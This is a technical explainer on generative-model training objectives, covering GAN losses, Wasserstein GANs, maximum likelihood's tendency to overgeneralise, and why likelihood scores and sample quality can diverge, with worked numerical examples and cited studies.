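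The 2014 paper stated that both generator losses lead to the same fixed point. Shannon and colleagues found that this holds only when the generator can reproduce P exactly. They trained a generator that could produce only a single bell curve on data from a mixture of two, one narrow and one wide. With the minimax loss, training approached the minimum of the Jensen–Shannon divergence. With the non-saturating loss, it approached the minimum of the softened reverse KL, at a different mean and width.

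A GAN can even be trained for maximum likelihood by setting the generator's cost for a sample to −D/(1 − D), which equals −P(x)/Q(x) when the discriminator is optimal. With that ratio held fixed, a small change in Q changes the average cost by −Σ (P/Q) × (change in Q), which is also the change in −Σ P log Q. The generator therefore follows the gradient of the forward KL without computing a likelihood. Goodfellow warns that the few most realistic samples in a batch then supply most of the gradient, so the updates are noisy.

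### Distributions that do not overlap

Arjovsky and Bottou identified a deeper problem with the minimax loss. If z has fewer dimensions than an image, the generated images lie on a surface of zero volume, and good evidence suggests that natural images concentrate near one too. Two such surfaces almost never coincide over any sizeable part, just as two curves drawn at random on paper may cross but will not run along each other. A discriminator can then be perfect, with D = 1 on practically all real images and D = 0 on practically all samples.

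In that case the Jensen–Shannon divergence is log 2, and moving the samples nearer to the data doesn't change it until the surfaces meet. Wherever P is positive, Q is zero and M is half of P, so KL(P||M) = log 2, and KL(Q||M) = log 2 for the same reason. The perfect discriminator is also flat around almost every sample, so it gives the generator no direction to move in. Arjovsky and Bottou proved that the minimax gradient shrinks to zero as a trained discriminator approaches the perfect one.

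They checked this on an image-generating GAN after 1, 10 and 25 passes through the training data. Each time, they froze the generator and trained a new discriminator from scratch. Its accuracy reached 100%, sometimes in fewer than 50 steps, even when the samples already looked good. The minimax gradient fell by as much as five orders of magnitude over 4,000 steps. The non-saturating gradient instead grew and became noisier, and updates based on it made the samples noticeably worse. Their theoretical explanation for this instability assumes that the errors in the discriminator and in its slope are independent at every point, an assumption they concede is too strong.

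Fedus and colleagues objected that a GAN can still learn when the divergence is flat. They placed the data on one line and the generator's initial samples on a parallel line, a case in which the Jensen–Shannon divergence gives no useful gradient. The non-saturating GAN nevertheless moved its samples onto the data. In practice a discriminator is rarely perfectly flat, and the non-saturating loss amplifies its small slopes. Results were good with five discriminator updates per generator update but worse with 100, which is consistent with the instability that Arjovsky and Bottou had measured. The generator also matched the data less closely in higher dimensions.

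Researchers disagreed about the remedy. Goodfellow argued for a strong discriminator, because only an optimal one estimates the density ratio correctly, and for a loss whose gradient does not vanish. Arjovsky and Bottou proposed adding noise to both the real and the generated images so that the two distributions overlap. They also pointed to a different measure of the distance between the distributions.

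### The Wasserstein objective

The Wasserstein distance W(P, Q), also called the earth mover's distance, is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn Q into P. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) compares it with the Jensen–Shannon divergence using two distributions on a line. If P puts all its probability at 0 and Q puts all of its at t, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is log 2 for every t other than 0, while the Wasserstein distance is |t|, which falls steadily as the points get closer.

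Finding the best way to move the probability directly is impractical for images, but a theorem called Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality gives an equivalent formula:

W(P, Q) = max over f of [average of f(x) over real data − average of f(x) over model samples]

The function f must be 1-Lipschitz, meaning that |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ ‖x − y‖ for every pair of inputs, so its slope never exceeds 1 in magnitude. Without this limit, scaling up f could make the difference arbitrarily large. For the two points on a line with t > 0, the function f(x) = −x attains the maximum, since f(0) − f(t) = 0 − (−t) = t.

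In a Wasserstein GAN, introduced in 2017, a network called the critic serves as f. It outputs an unrestricted score instead of a probability. Training adjusts the critic to widen the gap between its average scores on real and generated images, and adjusts the generator to raise the scores of its samples. In principle, the critic can be trained to its optimum without harming the generator, because the optimal critic's scores still rise towards the data.

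Limiting the slope of a neural network is difficult. The first Wasserstein GANs forced every weight of the critic to stay between −c and c. Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017), in *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*, found that this weight clipping produced overly simple critics. In a 12-layer critic, the gradients either exploded or vanished for each of the three values of c that they tried. They replaced clipping with a gradient penalty, so that the critic minimises

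average f over samples − average f over real data + λ × average of (‖∇f(x̂)‖ − 1)²

Each x̂ is a random point on the straight line between a real image and a generated one. The penalty is smallest when the critic's slope there is exactly 1, because the ideal critic has that slope along lines joining matched real and generated points. "Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs" sets λ to 10 and updates the critic five times for every generator update.

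To test stability, Gulrajani and colleagues drew 200 network designs at random and trained each one on small images with the gradient penalty and, separately, with the standard GAN loss. With the gradient penalty, 189 designs reached a moderately demanding automated score for image quality, compared with 42 with the standard loss. They did not claim that these designs were representative. Sample quality was comparable on designs that both methods could train, so the gradient penalty mostly improved reliability.

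The Wasserstein distance may not be the reason for that gain. Stanczuk, Etmann and colleagues (2021) gathered evidence in *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)* that the critic's loss approximates the distance poorly, and that more accurate approximations on small batches produce worse images. When they measured distance pixel by pixel, batches of real training images were on average farther from the data than a set of blurry cluster centres. A generator that actually minimised this distance would therefore tend to produce blurry images.

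Stanczuk and colleagues credit the limit on the critic's slope instead. Fedus and colleagues had already found that gradient penalties also improve the non-saturating GAN, on artificial and real data. In simulations, *A Wasserstein perspective of Vanilla GANs* (2024) found that limiting the discriminator's slope stabilises the original GAN, although in some cases the unrestricted version did equally well. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that a slope limit neither removes mode collapse nor ensures that training finds the best critic.

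### What the proofs assume

Goodfellow and colleagues proved that their minimax procedure converges to P under strong conditions. The proof assumes that g can produce any distribution and D can be any function. It also assumes that D reaches its optimum before every generator update, and that each update improves Q directly rather than through the parameters of a network. For a fixed D, the objective is linear in Q. The maximum over all D is therefore convex in Q, so gradient descent with small enough steps leads to the single minimum at Q = P.

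Real generators satisfy none of these conditions. Training changes the parameters of a network with limited capacity, and the objective is not convex in those parameters. The published paper states that "the proofs do not apply" in practice, and justifies the method by how well neural networks perform elsewhere. Stanczuk and colleagues list an optimal discriminator among the assumptions that fail in practice. Every link between a GAN loss and a divergence depends on that assumption, including those in the table above.

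The theory also assumes unlimited data. With a finite training set, an unrestricted discriminator could memorise the training images and reject everything else, and the best generator would then reproduce only those images. Maximum likelihood has the same degenerate solution, P̂. Goodfellow considers such copying unlikely in practice because the generator has no direct access to the training images.

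Even when the right equilibrium exists, gradient steps may not reach it. Take the game V = θψ, in which the generator changes θ to lower V and the discriminator changes ψ to raise it. The equilibrium is at θ = ψ = 0. With infinitely small steps, the pair (θ, ψ) circles this point forever. With simultaneous steps of size 0.1, its distance from the equilibrium grows by about 0.5% per step and is 145 times as large after 1,000 steps. *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (2018) analysed a non-saturating GAN with one parameter in each network. Near the equilibrium, the parameters of this GAN also move almost in a circle, and even with infinitely small steps they converge only at a logarithmic rate.

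## Why does maximum likelihood put probability where there is no data?

The 2014 paper on adversarial networks gave computational reasons for avoiding the likelihood. Huszár (2015), in *How (Not) to Train Your Generative Model*, argued that maximum likelihood is the wrong objective for producing realistic samples even when the likelihood is easy to compute, because the resulting models tend to overgeneralise.

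### Huszár's argument

The argument began with a fault in autoregressive models of text, which learn to predict each word from human-written text but generate each word from their own earlier output. One unlikely word creates a context unlike anything in the training set, and the rest of the passage may become nearly random. Earlier in 2015, Samy Bengio and colleagues had proposed a remedy called scheduled sampling, which replaces some words in the training passages with the model's own predictions.

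Huszár showed that scheduled sampling is inconsistent, meaning it can learn the wrong distribution even with unlimited data and a perfect model. Suppose the data consist of the phrases "New York" and "Los Angeles", equally often. If the model's guess always replaces the first word, that word carries no information about the second. The best prediction for the second word is then "York" or "Angeles" with probability one half each, whatever came before it. A model trained this way would write "New Angeles" or "Los York" half the time.

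Huszár looked instead for a cause that could affect every kind of generative model. Maximum likelihood minimises the forward KL divergence, KL(P||Q), where P is the data distribution and Q is the model. When the model is too simple for data with several modes, minimising this divergence tends to make it cover all of them, "at the cost of placing probability mass where P has none", which is called mode covering. A model trained by maximum likelihood would therefore show all the behaviour in the data and some that never occurs there. Minimising the reverse KL, KL(Q||P), leads to mode seeking, in which the model fits the largest mode well and may ignore the others.

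Huszár limited the claim to models whose samples people will look at, read or hear, as in image captioning, translation and speech synthesis. It does not apply to data compression or denoising. Huszár also noted that both divergences are consistent, so they lead to different models only when the data are limited or the model is misspecified. The accompanying blog post, *How to Train your Generative Models?*, adds that this is so in almost every case of practical interest.

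The paper supported its diagnosis with theory and a two-dimensional simulation, but did not measure how often trained models overgeneralise. It proposed a modified form of adversarial training as the alternative.

### What the forward KL penalises

The forward KL sums P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)) over all outputs. Where P(x) is positive and Q(x) approaches zero, this term grows without limit. Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, point out that the divergence becomes infinite if Q is zero throughout a region that holds some of the data. Where P(x) is zero, the term is zero however large Q(x) is. Arjovsky and Bottou concluded from the same comparison that maximum likelihood gives fake-looking samples an extremely small penalty.

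The cost is not zero, because the model's probabilities must sum to 1. Suppose that a share s of the model's samples never occurs in the data, and that the rest follow P exactly. Then Q(x) = (1 − s)P(x) for every real output, and the forward KL is

KL(P||Q) = −ln(1 − s)

If 10% of a model's samples are impossible, its negative log-likelihood rises by only 0.105 nats per example, because real data gets 10% less probability. The increase doesn't depend on how absurd the impossible samples are.

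Omissions increase the forward KL much more. Suppose that one kind of image makes up 10% of the data, and the model gives it a millionth of the probability it should have. If the rest of the model is as good as possible, the forward KL is 1.29 nats. At a trillionth, it is 2.67 nats, and it keeps rising as the probability falls.

Any probability placed on impossible samples lowers the likelihood, even if only slightly, so a model with no restrictions on Q would be trained to give them none. Overgeneralisation therefore requires more than a low penalty. Something must also tie the probability of real data to that of other outputs, so that training cannot raise one without raising the other. That link can come from a model that is too simple, a shortage of data, or a crude assumption about noise in the output.

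### Fitting one bell curve to two humps

The effect of a model that is too simple is easiest to see in one dimension. Let N(μ, v) denote a bell curve with mean μ and variance v. Half of the data come from N(−4, 1) and half from N(4, 1), and the model is a single bell curve. Its average log-density over the data is

−½ ln(2πv) − (average of (x − μ)²)/(2v)

The derivative with respect to μ is (average of x − μ)/v, which is zero when μ equals the mean of the data. The average of (x − μ)² is then the variance of the data, V. The derivative with respect to v becomes −1/(2v) + V/(2v²), which is zero when v = V. The maximum-likelihood bell curve therefore has the same mean and variance as the data, a property called moment matching. No other feature of the data affects the fit, so data forming one broad hump with the same mean and variance would produce the same model.

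In this example the mean is 0. The data have a variance of 1 around each centre, and each centre is 4 units from the mean, so V = 1 + 4² = 17. The fitted curve, N(0, 17), is highest at 0, where its density is about 720 times that of the data. About 37% of its samples fall between −2 and 2, an interval that contains only 2.3% of the data.

One could instead choose N(4, 1), which reproduces the right-hand hump and omits the left-hand one. The table compares the two models, with divergences in nats.

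| Model | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Samples between −2 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| N(0, 17), covers both humps | 0.72 | 2.10 | 37% |
| N(4, 1), covers one hump | 15.3 | 0.69 | 2.3% |

The forward KL is far lower for the broad curve, and the reverse KL is lower for the narrow one. The narrow curve's reverse KL of 0.69 is ln 2, because N(4, 1) has twice the density of the data almost everywhere it produces samples. N(−4, 1) has the same reverse KL. *Importance Weighted Score Matching for Diffusion Samplers with Enhanced Mode Coverage* (2025) describes the same pattern for bell curves fitted to two modes, with a single best fit under the forward KL and separate optima near the individual modes under the reverse KL.

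For N(0, 17), the gap between the humps accounts for most of the reverse KL but none of the forward KL. The interval from −2 to 2 contributes 1.46 of the 2.10 nats of reverse KL, but −0.05 nats to the forward KL, which totals 0.72. The forward KL comes mostly from the centres of the humps, where the broad curve is too low.

Moving the humps further apart makes the fit look worse but raises the forward KL only slowly. *Boltzmann Encoded Adversarial Machines* (Fisher, Smith and Walsh, 2018) shows this with a similar pair of bell curves. If the centres in the present example move to −8 and 8, the fitted curve becomes N(0, 65). Its forward KL is 1.39 nats, about twice as large as before, and its reverse KL is 11.1 nats, more than five times as large.

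### Limited capacity

The model in this example puts probability in the gap because a single bell curve cannot be high in two places and low between them. With a model made of two bell curves and unlimited data, maximum likelihood recovers both humps exactly, and the share of samples between −2 and 2 falls to the correct 2.3%. A finite training set adds little error here. For a correct model with k parameters and m examples, the expected forward KL is about k/(2m). Two bell curves have five parameters (two means, two variances and the share of data in one hump), so with 1,000 examples the expected forward KL is about 0.0025 nats.

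Maximum likelihood can overgeneralise even when the data have a single mode. Huszár's simulation used data from a two-dimensional Gaussian and a model restricted to equal variance in every direction. Suppose the data form a long, thin cloud, with a variance of 25 along its length and 1 across its width. Maximum likelihood gives the model the average, 13, in both directions. About 41% of its samples then lie more than 3 units from the cloud's centre line, compared with 0.3% of the data. Minimising the reverse KL would give a variance of about 1.9, which cuts that share to 3% but leaves most of the cloud's length poorly covered.

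Models far more flexible than a bell curve can show the same fault. *Testing machine-learned distributions against Monte Carlo data* (2026) trained a neural density model by maximum likelihood on simulations from particle physics. The main version had ten autoregressive blocks and learned from 20,000 samples. It recovered two separated modes but also placed an artificial bridge of probability between them. Other choices of network and sample size gave visually indistinguishable results, so a moderately larger network or sample did not remove the bridge.

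The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to the capacity that matters here, which is the ability to lower the probability of outputs between real examples without also lowering the probability of the examples themselves. A network with millions of parameters may lack this ability in some region, while a mixture of two bell curves, with five parameters in total, has it for the two-hump data.

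### Finite data

Even a model that could represent P exactly has to learn it from a limited number of examples, and the distribution with the highest likelihood on those examples is P̂, which only repeats them. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) points out that a maximum-likelihood model generalises only because its form, capacity and optimisation keep it from reaching P̂. The model can therefore produce new samples, good or bad, only if it falls short of the highest possible likelihood.

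The training likelihood provides little control over where a model puts probability outside the training data. Lucas, Shmelkov and colleagues (2019) write in *Adaptive Density Estimation for Generative Models* that it measures "how much" probability leaves the training data, "not where it goes". For example, two models might each give a probability of 0.0006 to every one of 1,000 training photographs, leaving 0.4 for other images. If one model spreads that 0.4 over realistic new photographs and the other spreads it over images of random static, their training likelihoods are still identical.

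Testing on photographs that were not used in training would reveal the second model's flaw, because it gives them no probability. The test is less effective at detecting the flaw in a mixture of the two models. A model that divides the remaining 0.4 of its probability equally between realistic photographs and static gives each new photograph half the probability that the first model does. Its log-likelihood is only 0.69 nats per photograph lower, although 20% of its samples are static.

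Lucas and colleagues describe two ordinary controls on generalisation. Regularisation, which discourages an overly close fit, affects how much probability the model places outside the training set. The network's architecture affects where that probability goes. For example, a network that processes every part of an image with the same filters tends to treat a shifted object much like the original. With unlimited data and capacity, a separate check on the samples would be redundant, since any probability placed on unrealistic images would lower the likelihood of real ones. Lucas and colleagues argue that with finite data, a discriminator can provide a further, learned control, and they combine it with maximum likelihood in a hybrid model.

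A language model gives probability to sequences it has never seen because the network treats similar passages similarly. Some of these sequences are good sentences and others are nonsense, and the training likelihood does not separate them. Aboulalaâ traces the model's ability to write valid new sentences to the infinite penalty for omissions, arguing that the model fills in the gaps because it has to cover every training passage. But the penalty does not require this, since P̂ covers every training passage and gives no probability to anything else.

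Random error from small batches and imperfect Markov chains may add to the problem. Fisher and colleagues argue that two models are indistinguishable in training when their likelihoods differ by less than the estimation error. Because many more models have a low forward KL than have both a low forward and a low reverse KL, they expect random changes to tend towards models with spurious modes or too much smoothing. They report that when restricted Boltzmann machines are trained in the ordinary way, the forward KL falls while the reverse KL tends to rise. The argument is heuristic, since they do not count the models of each kind. If it holds, a flexible model can overgeneralise even when better parameters exist.

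### Simple output noise

Many models treat an output as a network's prediction g(z) plus independent noise in each pixel. If the noise is Gaussian with a fixed standard deviation, maximising the log-density of an image x given z is the same as minimising the squared error ‖x − g(z)‖². When several images go with the same z, the squared error is smallest if g(z) is their average. Gladstone, Ji and Du (2026), in *Explorative Modeling*, stress that this remains true even with unlimited parameters and data. When they trained a model to turn noise directly into points from three separate clusters, with noise and points paired at random, it produced a single dot in the middle, and the same method produced a blur when applied to images.

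The averaging results from how values of z are paired with examples, as well as from the noise. A model could learn all three clusters if different values of z were paired with different clusters, but the data contain no information about which z belongs to which example. Gladstone and colleagues therefore let the model generate several candidates for each real example and train only on the closest one. With more candidates, the single dot separated into the three clusters. They explain that autoregressive and diffusion models avoid most of the averaging by dividing generation into small steps, each with nearly one right answer.

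A variational autoencoder's encoder can map different images to the same latent value z. In *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Variational Autoencoding Models*, Zhao, Song and Ermon (2017) showed that, for a given encoder and Gaussian noise with a fixed variance, the best prediction g(z) is the average of these images, weighted by how likely the encoder is to map each one to z. The remaining error is the variance of those images, summed over the pixels. When they tested this on handwritten digits with a two-dimensional z, the generated digits were fuzzy in the parts of the latent space where this variance was high and generally clear where it was low.

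Reducing the noise does not fully solve the problem. *Beta-Sigma VAE* (2024) distinguishes blur in reconstructed images from blur in generated ones. A low noise variance raises the likelihood and sharpens the reconstructions. But in the paper's comparison, a model with a high likelihood and fairly clear reconstructions generated blurry, unrealistic images. This is probably because, with little noise, the encoder gives each image its own small region of latent space, and a random z often lands between those regions.

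### Blur and implausible combinations

Averaging over alternatives causes blur, because it merges them into one picture and loses their fine detail. It does not explain implausible samples whose parts are each sharp and realistic but do not belong together. "New Angeles" contains two correctly spelled words, and the diffusion model of Aithal and colleagues sometimes drew the same clear shape twice in an image. The man with the extra finger, described at the start, is also not blurred.

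The two-hump data show the difference in one dimension. If a squared-error model gets no useful information from z, it predicts 0, the average of the humps, every time. Samples from the fitted curve N(0, 17) instead fall across the whole range, some within the humps and some between them. If the numbers were the positions of an object in a picture, the squared-error model would produce a smear, while many samples from the broad curve would show a sharp object in the wrong place.

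Independent noise can also produce unrealistic speckle instead of blur. Suppose a single z must account for two equally likely images of a ten-pixel white stroke on a black background, one with the stroke on the left and one with it on the right. With squared error, the best prediction has two grey strokes. If each pixel must instead be black or white, the best independent model makes each of the 20 stroke pixels white with probability one half. Its samples are mostly speckle, and only about one in 524,000 matches a real image. Zhao and colleagues proved in general that, with independent discrete pixels, the best model matches each pixel's probability separately, which produces excessive noise instead of blur.

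An autoregressive model would choose the first stroke pixel at random and then match all the others to it, so every sample would be a real image. Maximum likelihood can train all of these models, which differ only in the form of the output distribution.

Researchers disagree about why variational autoencoders produce blurry images. *Explicitly Minimizing the Blur Error of Variational Autoencoders* (2023) gives an explanation close to Huszár's, that the learned distribution has a larger variance than the data, so its samples are more diverse and include blurry images. Zhao and colleagues attribute blur to the way the variational autoencoder approximates maximum likelihood, rather than directly to maximum likelihood itself. They built a version that generates an image in several stages, each of which takes the previous attempt as input and adds latent variables. It produced sharp pictures of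 bedrooms while still using a squared-error loss on the pixels.

That result shows that blur is avoidable, but the approximation is not its only cause. The model that Gladstone and colleagues describe maximises an exact Gaussian likelihood and still predicts an average. In both cases, the output distribution is too simple for the set of images that share one input. Blurry samples are therefore weak evidence for the general claim that maximum likelihood overgeneralises, since a different output distribution can remove the blur without changing the objective.

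### The defence of maximum likelihood

Covering all the data is useful for some purposes, such as compression. A compression program based on Q can store an output x in about −log₂ Q(x) bits, and the forward KL, converted to bits, is the average number of extra bits used because Q differs from P. For the two-hump data, at any fixed fine precision, the broad curve N(0, 17) uses about 1 extra bit per number, while the narrow curve N(4, 1) uses about 22. The narrow curve uses more because it assigns extremely long codes to half of the data, whereas the broad curve only reserves short codes for values that almost never occur.

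Coverage also matters when a model will receive further training. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) studies how well pretrained language models cover the responses that later training may need. It also shows that an infinite forward KL can exaggerate a failure. If a response makes up 0.1% of the data distribution, a training set of 100 examples will miss it about 90% of the time. When that happens, a model that records frequencies gives the response zero probability, so the forward KL is infinite even though the model covers 99.9% of the distribution. In such cases, the uncovered share shrinks roughly as 1/m, where m is the number of training examples.

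Li and Malik raised a more direct objection to Huszár's preference for the reverse KL. The argument for the reverse KL compares the model with the true distribution P, but in practice we have only the training set. If we replace P with P̂, the distribution of the training examples, the reverse KL is infinite for any model that ever produces something outside the training set. Suppose a model repeats training photographs 99.9% of the time and otherwise produces one excellent new photograph. Its reverse KL is infinite, while its forward KL can be as low as 0.001 nats. Minimising the reverse KL against a finite training set would therefore rule out any model that generalises.

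Huszár had already acknowledged this technical problem, calling the reverse KL impractical as a training objective because it is not well defined for an empirical distribution and a smooth model. The objection therefore rules out training directly on the reverse KL, but it does not refute the explanation of why maximum likelihood puts probability where there is no data. In practice, adversarial training also avoids the reverse KL's strict prohibition on placing probability away from the training examples, as long as the discriminator learns general features of the data instead of memorising the training images.

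Li and Malik also warn that good samples can be misleading when a model is free to drop modes. They distinguish precision, the ability to generate plausible samples, from recall, the ability to generate all the modes of the data. In the two-hump example, N(4, 1) has nearly perfect precision but misses half of the data. If a training method ensures full recall, better samples mean that the model has come closer to P. Otherwise, they may only mean that the model has stopped generating the difficult cases.

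Li and Malik also argue that precision trades off against recall only when the model's capacity is fixed. They recommend keeping maximum likelihood and making the model larger, because a larger model has more parameters to determine and so needs every training example. Their own models, trained with the nearest-sample method, produced reasonable small images without noticeable blur, though they did not claim that these images matched the best available. However, added capacity helps only if it relaxes the restriction that causes the problem. Adding a second bell curve removes the false samples between the two humps, but a squared-error model would still average over images that share the same input, however many parameters it had.

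## Does a high likelihood mean good samples?

The forward KL rises by only −ln(1 − s) when a share s of a model's samples never occurs in the data. This penalty is so weak that a model can have an excellent likelihood even when nearly all of its samples are noise, as Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015) showed in *A Note on the Evaluation of Generative Models*. They also showed that a model with a terrible likelihood can produce perfect-looking samples.

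### A good model diluted with noise

Let Q be a model with a high likelihood, and let N be a model that produces random static. A mixture of the two draws from Q 1% of the time and from N otherwise:

Q_mix(x) = 0.01 Q(x) + 0.99 N(x)

The second term cannot be negative, so

log Q_mix(x) ≥ log Q(x) − log 100

With s = 0.99 in the formula above, the mixture loses at most log 100, or about 4.61 nats, per image, even though 99 of every 100 samples are static.

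The loss of 4.61 nats is the same for images of any size, whereas log-likelihoods grow with the number of pixels. Researchers usually report bits per dimension, which is the negative log-likelihood in base 2 divided by the number of pixel values. Lower is better, and a model that treats all 256 brightness levels of every pixel as equally likely scores 8. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 pixel values, and 4.61 nats is 6.64 bits, so the static adds about 0.002 bits per dimension. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of images this size, Glow (a normalizing flow from 2018) scores 3.35 and DDPM++ (a diffusion model from 2020) scores 2.99. The difference between them is more than 160 times the amount the static adds.

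Technical choices also change the score by much more than 0.002. Pixel values are whole numbers, so a model with a continuous density can place a narrow spike on each of the 256 levels and raise its log-density without limit. The usual remedy is to add random noise between 0 and 1 to every pixel value. Theis and colleagues show that the average log-density of the noisy images then never exceeds the log-probability of the original images under a matching discrete model. Published scores are still hard to compare. According to *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching* (Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli, 2025), preprocessing, the conversion between continuous and discrete probabilities, and the type of estimator can shift results by 0.5 bits per dimension or more.

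The diluted model would still be useful for other tasks, such as filling in the missing part of a photograph. Bayes' rule weights the two components by how well each explains the visible part. For a complete CIFAR-10 image, a model that scores 3 bits per dimension gives a log-probability more than 10,000 nats above that of uniform static. This far outweighs the 99-to-1 odds in favour of static, so in practice all the predictions come from the good component. Theis and colleagues conclude that one should evaluate a model on the task it is meant for.

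### A table of memorised images

A lookup table that returns a random training image produces perfect samples, but it gives every new image a probability of zero. Adding imperceptible Gaussian noise to the stored images makes the likelihood finite but still very low. If the noise has a standard deviation of one brightness level, and a new photograph differs from the closest stored one by 25 levels in a typical pixel, each pixel value adds about 25²/2 ≈ 313 nats, or 450 bits, to the negative log-likelihood. Under a model that generates uniform static, each pixel value adds only 8 bits.

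To rule out copying, researchers often show each sample beside the most similar training image. A lookup table can pass this check if it stores slightly altered training images. Theis and colleagues cropped 28 × 28 pixel windows from the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, then shifted the windows by a few pixels. In one example, a two-pixel shift was hardly visible but changed which training crop was nearest.

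Replacing the static in the mixture with a lookup table gives a model that does well on both measures. Its samples look real at least 99% of the time, and its likelihood is at most 4.61 nats below that of Q. Neither a good likelihood nor plausible samples guarantees the other.

A sufficiently low forward KL guarantees that few samples are impossible, since a model that produces a share s of impossible samples has a forward KL of at least −ln(1 − s). If the forward KL is below 0.01 nats, at most 1% of the samples can be impossible. But the score measured on a test set is the negative log-likelihood, which is the forward KL plus the entropy of the data. Nobody knows the entropy of natural images, so we can't tell from a model's score whether its forward KL is 0.01 or 100 nats.

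These constructions also do not show how likelihood and sample quality are related among similar models that people actually train. Theis and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Gerhard and colleagues in which models with higher likelihoods produced samples that more often fooled human observers. The study used small image patches, and all the models were trained to minimise the forward KL. Theis and colleagues caution that the correlation may disappear for other training objectives, or even for another set of models.

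### Parzen windows

The generator in adversarial training has no usable density, so early papers estimated one with a Parzen window. The method draws n samples x₁, …, xₙ from the model, places a Gaussian with standard deviation σ on each, and averages their densities at a test image x:

Q̂(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ N(x; xᵢ, σ²)

Here N(x; xᵢ, σ²) is the density at x of a Gaussian centred on xᵢ. The value of σ is the one that works best on a separate set of real images.

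Goodfellow and colleagues compared their first adversarial network with older models on MNIST by estimating log-likelihood from about 10,000 generated samples. The adversarial network scored 225 nats, against 214 for a generative stochastic network and 138 for a deep belief network. They warned that this method has fairly high variance and works poorly in high dimensions, but they knew of no better one.

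Theis and colleagues showed that the resulting ranking can be absurd. They used k-means, a simple clustering method, to summarise the MNIST training images by 10,000 cluster centres, and treated randomly chosen centres as samples. These scored 313 nats, while real training images, which are samples from the data distribution itself, scored only 243. The true log-likelihood of the k-means model is minus infinity, because it can produce only the 10,000 centres.

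A likely reason is that a cluster centre is an average. If the digits in a cluster vary around their centre with variance v in each pixel, the squared distance per pixel is about v from the centre to a new digit, but about 2v between two real digits. The Parzen window depends only on distance, so it can favour a slightly blurred average over a real image. The score of 225 is therefore weak evidence about the quality of the original adversarial network.

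### Annealed importance sampling

A Parzen window amounts to averaging Q(x|z) over random draws of z from the prior, so it fails for the reason given earlier. Annealed importance sampling reaches the right values of z gradually. It uses a series of distributions proportional to

Q(z) × Q(x|z)^β

with β rising from 0 to 1. At β = 0 this is the prior, and at β = 1 it is the posterior. Each run has four steps:

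1. Draw z from the prior and set a weight w to 1.
2. Raise β slightly, by an amount δ, and multiply w by Q(x|z)^δ.
3. Move z with a Markov chain step that preserves the distribution for the new β.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until β reaches 1.

The average of the final weights over many runs is an unbiased estimate of Q(x). In the earlier example, the posterior occupied 10⁻⁵⁰ of the prior's range, so direct sampling needed about 10⁵⁰ draws. If this reduction is split into 10,000 equal stages, each stage narrows the range by only about 1%, and a modest number of Markov chain steps can adjust the samples to that change.

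The logarithm of the estimate tends to be too low, and the chance that it exceeds the true value by b nats or more is below e⁻ᵇ. Wu and colleagues also obtained an estimate that tends to be too high, by running the procedure backwards from an exact posterior sample. Such a sample is available only for images the model generated, because the z that produced each one is known. On these images, the two estimates differed by less than 2 nats for five of six networks and by about 10 nats for the sixth.

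### Adversarial and variational networks compared

Wu and colleagues trained networks of the same two sizes, with 10 and 50 latent dimensions, as variational autoencoders, adversarial networks and generative moment matching networks. The last of these learn by matching statistics of the samples to those of the data. All models had Gaussian noise with a fixed variance. The table gives their average log-densities on MNIST in nats.

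| Network | Test images | Training images | Test images, Parzen estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variational, 50 dimensions | 991 | 1,299 | 351 |
| Adversarial, 50 dimensions | 627 | 648 | 300 |
| Moment matching, 50 dimensions | 593 | 607 | 277 |
| Variational, 10 dimensions | 705 | 791 | 409 |
| Adversarial, 10 dimensions | 329 | 347 | 260 |
| Moment matching, 10 dimensions | 347 | 359 | 263 |

The variational autoencoders have much higher likelihoods than the other networks of the same size. The Parzen estimates miss most of this difference, and they rank the larger variational autoencoder below the smaller one, although its likelihood is almost 300 nats higher. Judging likelihood from samples is no more reliable, since Wu and colleagues could not see a difference in quality between samples from the two adversarial networks, whose likelihoods also differ by about 300 nats.

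Many researchers had suspected that adversarial networks produce good samples by memorising training images. A network that did so would have a much higher likelihood on training images than on test images. The gap is only 21 nats for the larger adversarial network, compared with 307 for the variational autoencoder.

The adversarial network does omit part of the data. Among 100 of its samples, 37 were 1s and only one was a 2. But this imbalance explains little of the 364-nat difference in likelihood, because giving a digit a tenth of its proper share lowers the log-likelihood by at most ln 10 ≈ 2.3 nats. Wu and colleagues therefore looked for finer omissions. They took a selection of real digits, used annealed importance sampling to find a latent value that could have produced each one, and generated an image from that value. The variational autoencoders reproduced the digits almost perfectly.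 The other networks failed to reproduce some, including training images, which suggests that they could not generate certain ways of writing a digit.

These numbers depend on the assumed noise. A variational autoencoder that could adjust the noise in each pixel reached at least 2,200 nats, partly because the pixels at the edge of an MNIST image are almost always black. Allowing for non-Gaussian errors improved all six networks but did not explain the variational autoencoders' advantage.

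Later adversarial networks generate far more realistic and varied images, but their likelihoods are still poor. *Intriguing Properties of Modern GANs* compares them with other models on CIFAR-10. StyleGAN-XL has a better FID than DDPM++, at 1.88 against 2.92. (FID measures how much a set of generated images differs from real ones, and lower is better.) But its likelihood is much worse, at 7.27 bits per dimension against 2.99, which is not much better than the 8 for uniformly random pixels. The comparison is rough because part of this difference comes from the Gaussian noise that StyleGAN-XL needs in order to have a density.

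A second test in the same paper, which does not depend on that noise, uses gradient descent to find the latent value whose image is closest to a given picture. For pictures that StyleGAN-XL had generated, the search recovered almost identical images. For training photographs of birds, it returned realistic pictures of different birds, with errors about ten times as large. The network can thus produce convincing birds without being able to produce the particular birds it was trained on. The search might have missed better latent values, but its success on generated pictures makes that less likely.

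### High density and plausibility

The likelihood of a single image also doesn't reliably indicate whether it belongs with the training data. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues trained normalizing flows, variational autoencoders and autoregressive models on CIFAR-10, which shows animals and vehicles. All three types assigned higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers from another dataset, SVHN, than to CIFAR-10 images. The same happened with other pairs of datasets, such as when models were trained on celebrity faces and tested on house numbers.

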